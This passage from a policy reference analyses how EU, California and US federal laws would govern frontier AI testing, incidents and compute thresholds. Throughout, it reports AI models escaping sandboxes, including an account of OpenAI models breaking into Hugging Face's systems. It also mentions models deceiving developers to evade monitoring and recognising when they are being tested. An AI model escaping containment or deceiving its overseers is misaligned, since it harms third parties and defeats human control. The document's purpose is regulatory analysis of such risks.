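The companies' most obvious defence is that the models were in testing. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the Act has several separate rules on this, rather than the single "research exemption" that news reports refer to. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 3(63) excludes models still in research or development from the definition of a general-purpose model.

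The research exemption in Article 2(6) probably won't help OpenAI or Anthropic much. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law between scientific research, which is small-scale work under controlled conditions, and research that develops a product. That reading would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not a frontier model that the company hopes to sell. A model that breaks into someone else's servers would also fail the requirement of controlled conditions.

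Article 2(8) is a much better defence. It explicitly covers testing, and Recital 25, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, applies it to product-oriented research as well. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from this and from the definition that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Protecting tests also makes practical sense, because developers who expected to be punished for what they found might run easier tests.

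Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a sandbox, so calling the escape a real-world test because it reached Hugging Face's live systems stretches the wording.

A better reply concerns models that a company already uses internally. Pistillo's argument has three steps:

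1. A company puts an AI system into service when it first uses the system itself, even if nobody else can.
2. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.
3. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk, which should "always" be subject to the Act's duties.

In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission agreed with the third step. But the argument relies heavily on a recital, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. Recital 97 also repeats the exclusion for models in research and development directly after the word "always". It is also unclear whether a company in California puts a system into service "in the Union" if none of its European staff use it.

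The most convincing reply relies on the duties that apply once the developer sells the model. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 114 calls for tests before a model first goes on the market and for measures throughout its lifecycle. Under Recital 97, the exclusion for research does not excuse a developer from complying once it sells the model. The duty to notify the Commission before training ends would also make little sense if the law disregarded everything before release. Once the model is on sale, the Commission could treat an earlier escape as evidence that the developer had assessed its risks badly, without regulating the test itself. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who expect such an argument.

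Applied to Heron, these arguments give the following results.

| What happens | Does the Act reach it? |
|---|---|
| Heron escapes in a test, and Larkfield never uses or sells it | Probably not |
| Larkfield's staff in Dublin start using Heron in July | Arguably, if the courts accept Pistillo's reading |
| Larkfield uses Heron only in the United States | Doubtful, though the rules on AI systems may apply if staff in the EU use its output |
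| Larkfield sells Heron in the EU in October | Yes, including how it dealt with the risks it found in July |

The Commission's case is therefore strongest against a developer that has since sold the model involved, or a close successor, in the EU. It is weakest against a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research, where the danger may be greatest. An amendment that explicitly addressed internal use, as California's law does, would do more to settle the question than years of argument over recitals.

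### Can the AI Office use its powers?

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If a dozen developers had models with systemic risk, that would be three or four people per developer. These staff have to read long technical reports, follow up incidents and prepare decisions that companies with large legal teams will challenge in court.

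Outsiders provide some of the missing expertise. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who advise on testing methods and can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and about AI that improves itself. The Commission also plans to draw on specialised AI safety firms, which may also work for developers. It would therefore need to check them for the same conflicts of interest that affect private auditors.

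The AI Office can already use its power to request information, and seems to be using it well. To find out how a sandbox failed, it needs good questions and access to the logs, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers makes the replies more reliable than voluntary disclosures. Testing a frontier model is much harder. The Commission would have to draw out the model's full abilities, guard against the model recognising that it is being tested, and contain a model that may have escaped from its developer. Even the British institute, which has years of practice at such testing, lost control of its own tests in July.

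Bertuzzi adds that officials have little experience to draw on and that scientists don't agree on how to prevent large-scale harm. Critics also disagree about what the Commission should prioritize. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it against spending all its effort on hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights, but 40 people can't cover both thoroughly.

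Pressure from Washington may limit the Commission more than its staffing does. Nearly all the developers concerned are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had with the EU's rules on digital markets. Recalling a leading American model would cause a much larger dispute than a fine would, and Europeans would lose a tool that many of them rely on.

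Article 93 offers a less drastic option. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, commit to cutting off internet access during certain tests, keeping full logs and letting outsiders inspect their sandboxes. The Commission could check such a commitment without being as skilled as the companies at testing models. It could also word the commitment to cover their next models, which matters because both companies released new models in September, before the Commission had announced its requests.

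## California's frontier AI law and the limits of compute thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly covers internal use, so it avoids the argument over recitals that the European Commission faces. In other respects it requires less of developers than EU law does. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It doesn't prescribe any test, and no official can use it to delay a release or stop a training run.

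### What the 2024 bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much closer to a testing regime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the legislature left out the following year. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. Fines could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. According to the bill summary in the California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

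Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Critics had also objected that a complete shutdown was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source models, presumably because a developer can't switch off copies that other people run. Newsom then convened a working group, and its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

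Wiener's second bill followed that advice, and late amendments scaled it back further. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis. Newsom signed the bill that month, although ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

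A bill introduced in December 2026, AB 1, would restore several of the lost duties in a different form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AB 1 (introduced December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety duty for a new model | Before training | By release | Before internal use |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
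| Stopping a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | No power | State can suspend training, use or release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour |

### What SB 53 covers

As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

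The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

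A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must follow the framework but can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore lawfully withdraw its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

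By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. These duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

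The law's most unusual rule covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office can therefore learn about a dangerous model that the developer never sells. But the developer writes the summary, the public can't see it, and the law gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or test the model.

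### Which incidents count

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

1. someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

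Heron's three escapes in July would not count, because nobody was hurt and Larkfield had designed the test to see whether Heron would try to escape. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is harder to classify. No injuries were reported, so the fourth kind is the most likely to apply. Lawyers could then argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely avoided notice, and what the test was designed to bring out.

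Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the web page for AB 1, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold. It also says the public knows about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them. The reporting rule may not cover the most serious AI break-in of its first year, so it needs a broader definition of a reportable incident, whatever its deadline.

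Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, while the EU could fine a company of similar size €15 million.

The whistleblower rules are stronger, but they protect only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The rules protect reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to act. They do not protect reports to outside evaluators, so they would probably not have helped the OpenAI researcher whose dispute with the company concerned contact with METR.

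### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version that FPF compared with SB 53, before Governor Kathy Hochul acted on the bill, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it much more like California's law. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires third-party safety audits. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, does, and a press release carried by Capitol Releases describes it as the first American law to do so.

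### What the state can verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of how to apply SB 53. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma: if legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write later laws.

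The law relies much more on trust than on verification. From published documents, an official can check whether a framework exists, whether the developer gave reasons for changing it, and whether a report appeared on time. The official can't check whether the developer ran its tests as described, whether the testers made a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, or what a summary of internal risk left out. ARI also complains that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

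Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, and they want California to increase its supply of evaluators, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also stress decisions officials must make now, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which incident reports to handle first. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

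California has begun to address the supply of evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A registry makes auditors easier to find, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one.

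### The ASSURE Act

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. These risks would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Reportable incidents would include losses of control like those of summer 2026.

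The largest change is that the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. This would remove the main weakness of the White House accord, under which each company picks and pays its own auditor. An evaluator inside Larkfield could see the fortnightly test results as they came in and ask about Heron's change of behaviour in June, before the July gate. But an evaluator who works beside the same people for months could become reluctant to embarrass them, so the state would need to rotate evaluators and have others check some of their work.

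The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Of the other powers described so far in this reference, only the FDA's clinical hold on a drug trial can stop work in progress as directly. California's power is meant for emergencies, though, and Heron's escapes might not qualify, because a second barrier stopped them. The state might therefore have no say over an ordinary decision to continue after a bad test.

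The people who order a halt also have to understand what they are halting. Acting on a false alarm could set a developer's training back by weeks, but the order may come too late if they wait until they are certain. The evaluators would help by giving the office its own source of information inside the company.

In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill text, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 but expects its technical problems to need fixing. Mowshowitz also disputes the charge that such bills favour the leading companies by keeping out competitors, arguing that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers and so would put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for the evaluators and the emergency orders, but less so for the paperwork, which a company with a hundred lawyers can handle more easily than one that has just crossed the threshold.

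Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill, the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and several OpenAI employees have spoken in favor of it. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and let the state limit how much computing power a developer uses for frontier research. Both could conflict with a draft federal law that would override state rules on model development for three years.

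### Why 10^26 is out of date

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer. The statement appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

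Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under California law. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer and needs a framework. But SB 53 would not require it to publish risk assessment results for a Claude model below that threshold, or to tell the state about risks from using that model internally.

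The threshold has become outdated because algorithms have improved. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. The estimate is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower rate.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises sixfold |
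|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Even at the slower rate, the model needs only a ninth of the original computation after two years.

AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months, and Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 14 months before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the signing would need about 1.2 × 10^25 when AB 1 was introduced, so the new threshold would do little more than restore the law's original reach. It would cover Heron, whose pre-training takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, Heron would count only if Larkfield used more than three times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

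One defense of the threshold is that it is meant to identify the leading companies, not a fixed level of ability. If those companies keep using more computation, their best models will stay above it, while newer models that match last year's with less computation will fall below. This is partly right, since ordinary developers should not need a state evaluator to match an old model. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be no less dangerous in 2028, when more people can afford to train it. McCandlish's disclosure also shows that the threshold now misses some of the leading models.

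Nesov gives a better defence of compute thresholds, arguing that a low figure for most models is weak evidence of how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. If the first Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov supposes, and methods that became available in 2026 cut that to a third, an equally able model would still need 10^26. A compute threshold could then keep covering the strongest models for a while, though this depends on guesses about figures that Anthropic hasn't published.

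Those guesses are often wrong. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but has since lowered the estimate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes another researcher's speculation that Mythos used about 10^27. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, added a note to an article after Anthropic got in touch to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model (quoted in Willison, 2025). If attentive outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, the state will mostly learn from developers when their models have crossed the threshold.

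The definition also doesn't mention distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. It counts the operations used to train a model and any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. A developer could train a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell a distilled version trained with 5 × 10^25. SB 53 would cover the large model, but arguably not the one that customers use.

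### Spending, revenue or capability?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible criteria for comparing compute thresholds with the alternatives.

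| Basis | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Poorly | Misses more models as algorithms improve |
| Revenue (SB 53: over $500 million) | Yes | Fairly easily | Misses a rich company with nothing to sell |
| Research spending (AB 1: over $100 million a year) | Mostly | With access to the accounts | Depends on what counts as frontier research |
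| Capability | No | Only with access and good tests | Misses a model that testers examined badly |

Revenue is the easiest measure to check but the least related to danger. A start-up could raise $2 billion, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and have no customers. SB 53 would treat the start-up as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework or have to send the state reports on internal use.

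AB 1 deals with this by reserving its strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Counting annual spending means that a company can meet the threshold even if each training run is cheap. This is an important advantage, since Anthropic told Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But a company might describe some of its research as product development, and a spending threshold also becomes outdated because a fixed sum buys a more capable model every year.

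Nobody can apply a capability threshold until there is a model to test. Such a threshold also rewards careless testing if the developer runs the tests, because a developer whose tests miss a capability avoids the obligations it would trigger.

Spending looks like the best of the four criteria for choosing which developers to cover, with a low compute threshold added to include any company that spends little but trains a large model. State evaluators could then apply capability thresholds to all of a covered developer's models, including distilled ones.

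Someone would still have to keep the numbers current. Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only advise, and the legislature must pass any change. If that takes a year, algorithms may become six times as efficient in the meantime. A law could instead automatically lower its compute threshold by a factor of six each year. After three years, however, AB 1's threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 4.6 × 10^22, low enough to cover university laboratories and small firms. The law would therefore also need a minimum spending threshold and an agency with the power to stop the cuts when they no longer made sense.

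## Plans for a federal law: developers' proposals and bills in Congress

Congress can override, or "preempt", California's law. In June 2026 two of its members published a draft that would have done so for three years. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed their own plans for federal testing. By early December members of Congress had written three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

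### What the developers proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Under the blueprint, private assessors would evaluate frontier models but could not block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the plan's check on releases would only be as strong as the US testing centre, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. The centre's small budget makes that doubtful.

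The institute also asks why OpenAI wants to create a profession of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be faster and more independent. That seems right for the next few years, because new firms would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the government and would depend on the developers for work.

OpenAI's blueprint also accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms, and that following the rules should not give them a blanket exemption. Liability could help enforce the rest of the plan, but the blueprint states it only as a principle. Someone would still have to decide which harms count, what a victim must prove and who pays when a customer has modified the model.

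Anthropic's June plan, the Advanced AI Framework, was modeled on aviation and would let the government block a deployment or reverse one that had already happened. The power to reverse a deployment matters because some faults appear only in use, as they did with the 737 MAX, but it is little help once a developer has published a model's weights.

Google proposed an industry-funded body that would review models for 30 days. The British institute's first two tiers of testing take about that long, so the review would leave almost no time for the volunteer trials that should follow a worrying result. Industry funding would also raise the problem of capture that FINRA's critics describe.

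A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, but a federal law would slow its American rivals too. All three companies would benefit from this, so it is plausible that they sincerely want rules, though each also has reason to prefer rules it already meets.

### The fight over state laws

Proposals for compulsory federal testing are older than these plans. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring any developer above a compute threshold to submit its models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

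The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was much longer, at 269 pages. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June with four colleagues from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, much as California already does.

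Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. But if Congress overrode state laws on the day a bill was signed and the bill's own duties began a year later, developers would be bound by neither for a year. And if the federal rules turned out to be weak, no state could strengthen them until the three-year preemption ended.

The draft's opponents mostly made this second point. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, refused to support the draft on the day it appeared (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework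 for frontier safety so far but judged that preemption made it do more harm than good.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts on frontier models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they went from draft to bill in seven weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would override state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI in general.

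Preemption returned in a Senate negotiators' draft, according to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft also included a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, describe fears among Democrats that Republicans would push through a bill of their choice between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

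None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws. A Republican who accepts federal regulation mainly to get rid of state regulation has little reason to support a bill that leaves both in place. This may be why Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan on the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

### The FRONTIER Act in detail

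The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* shows how a federal scheme based on private testers might work. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the testers. The testers would be independent verification organisations, which several states have also considered.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California's law does, and sorts their developers by size over the previous three years.

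| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check this |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed organisation |

A company has to meet both figures. The start-up with $2 billion, a very large model and no customers would avoid the main duties here, as it does in California, because it has no revenue.

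The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense for revenue and spending because of inflation, but it is a mistake for compute. Better algorithms let developers train increasingly capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary would have no power to bring those models under the law.

The July text improves on California's definition of a reportable incident. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The Act also counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

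Its safety standard is much more debatable. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $100 billion. A developer that could credibly forecast benefits of $150 billion would meet the standard.

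Regulators weigh benefits against risks for medicines too, but the patient who takes the drug gets both. With advanced AI, the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, while other people bear much of the risk. A fixed upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe would protect those people better. Testers can't yet measure that chance well enough to apply either the limit or the cost-benefit test with confidence, but the cost-benefit test also needs a forecast of the benefits, which the developer is best placed to exaggerate.

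### Licensed testers and their incentives

Each organisation that wants a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it will use. The Under Secretary then decides whether the plan is adequate, so the government doesn't have to write a single national test. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, defends this approach. He argues that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better than fixed rules.

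Competition could also push testers towards easy tests. To deter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections. The organisation can keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

This could change the decision of the auditor who stood to lose $20 million in fees by reporting Heron's fault but faced an expected cost of only $5 million for keeping quiet. If discovery also cost the auditor a licence worth $300 million in future work, the expected cost of silence would be 0.1 × ($50 million + $300 million), or $35 million, which is more than the fees lost by reporting. However, an auditor can protect itself by recommending repairs for every conceivable weakness, and the developer may then have trouble telling which ones matter. The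 rules would therefore need to make auditors rank what they find.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft law among members of Congress, and that it had obtained a copy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

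Independent evaluators would assess developers and their models periodically. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Counting from completion is a weakness, because an evaluator that discovered the danger on 3 July and finished its assessment on 30 July could wait until 2 August to report it.

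The fullest criticism of the draft, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), compares it with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that the government has licensed | Evaluators who certify themselves and register |
| How to stop a model | The government can suspend development or deployment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
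| Who sets requirements for testers | The Commerce Department, which can update them | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law |
| State laws | Overrides those on audits, incident reports and disclosures | Overrides laws on frontier AI, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would conflict with California's AB 1, which would let the state suspend a model in an emergency.

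Critics are mostly right that the draft weakened Anthropic's June plan. The company's spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the framework Anthropic had advocated since June. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it requires testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and strong security. Those elements match the June plan, and the government can still block a model. But it would have to convince a judge first, which the FAA doesn't have to do before it grounds an aircraft. A plan modelled on aviation that leaves out this power loses a large part of what made aviation a useful model.

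Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved after the Commerce Department's export letter in June. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who concludes that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change.

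### Three bills in December

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare these two bills and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
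|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main gate | Government can block a dangerous model | Approval before release | Tests before internal use and before release |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal standard | The regulator, which grants or refuses approval | Safety standards that the government sets |
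| State laws | Stronger ones stay in force | Stronger ones stay in force | Stronger ones stay in force |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's system because a developer can't release an advanced model until the regulator agrees. This lets the regulator wait for better evidence. If it could only block releases, it would have to build a case against the model while the developer prepared to launch it. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to require them at every company, not only those that volunteer.

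The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which neither of the other two proposals would do, and it is the only one of the three that now has a Republican sponsor. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. It also promises civil penalties, an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and due process for the companies.

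The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then presumably claim its losses from OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant its models to break in. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harms that no official has thought to test for. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

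### Limits on how fast abilities may grow

The other bills deal with models one at a time, but the SAFE AI Act would also let the US testing centre control the pace of development. The centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models, and to maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

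A limit on capability growth addresses the danger directly, but the centre would have to measure that growth reliably. If a company may gain no more than ten points on some index in three months, it can stay within the limit by testing its new model carelessly. A saturated test would also show almost no growth.

Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but effective compute can grow even if a company adds no machines. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, a company that keeps its computing power constant has six times the effective compute. To limit that growth to threefold, the centre would have to make the company halve its computing power.

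Suppose AI systems double the pace of research, so that algorithms improve 36-fold (6 × 6) in a year, as much as they would otherwise improve in two. To stay within the same bound, the company would have to cut its computing power to a twelfth (3 ÷ 36). Long before that point, it would be simpler to limit how much of the research AI systems may do by themselves, which is probably why the draft also includes human oversight.

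Under this wording, the company sets the bounds it must respect. If the centre can't reject a generous bound, companies will choose bounds they would never have reached anyway. Developers already set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, with uneven results.

A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct the centre to track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tracking has to come first, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they don't measure. But the bill would leave the centre without the power to slow this research if it accelerated.

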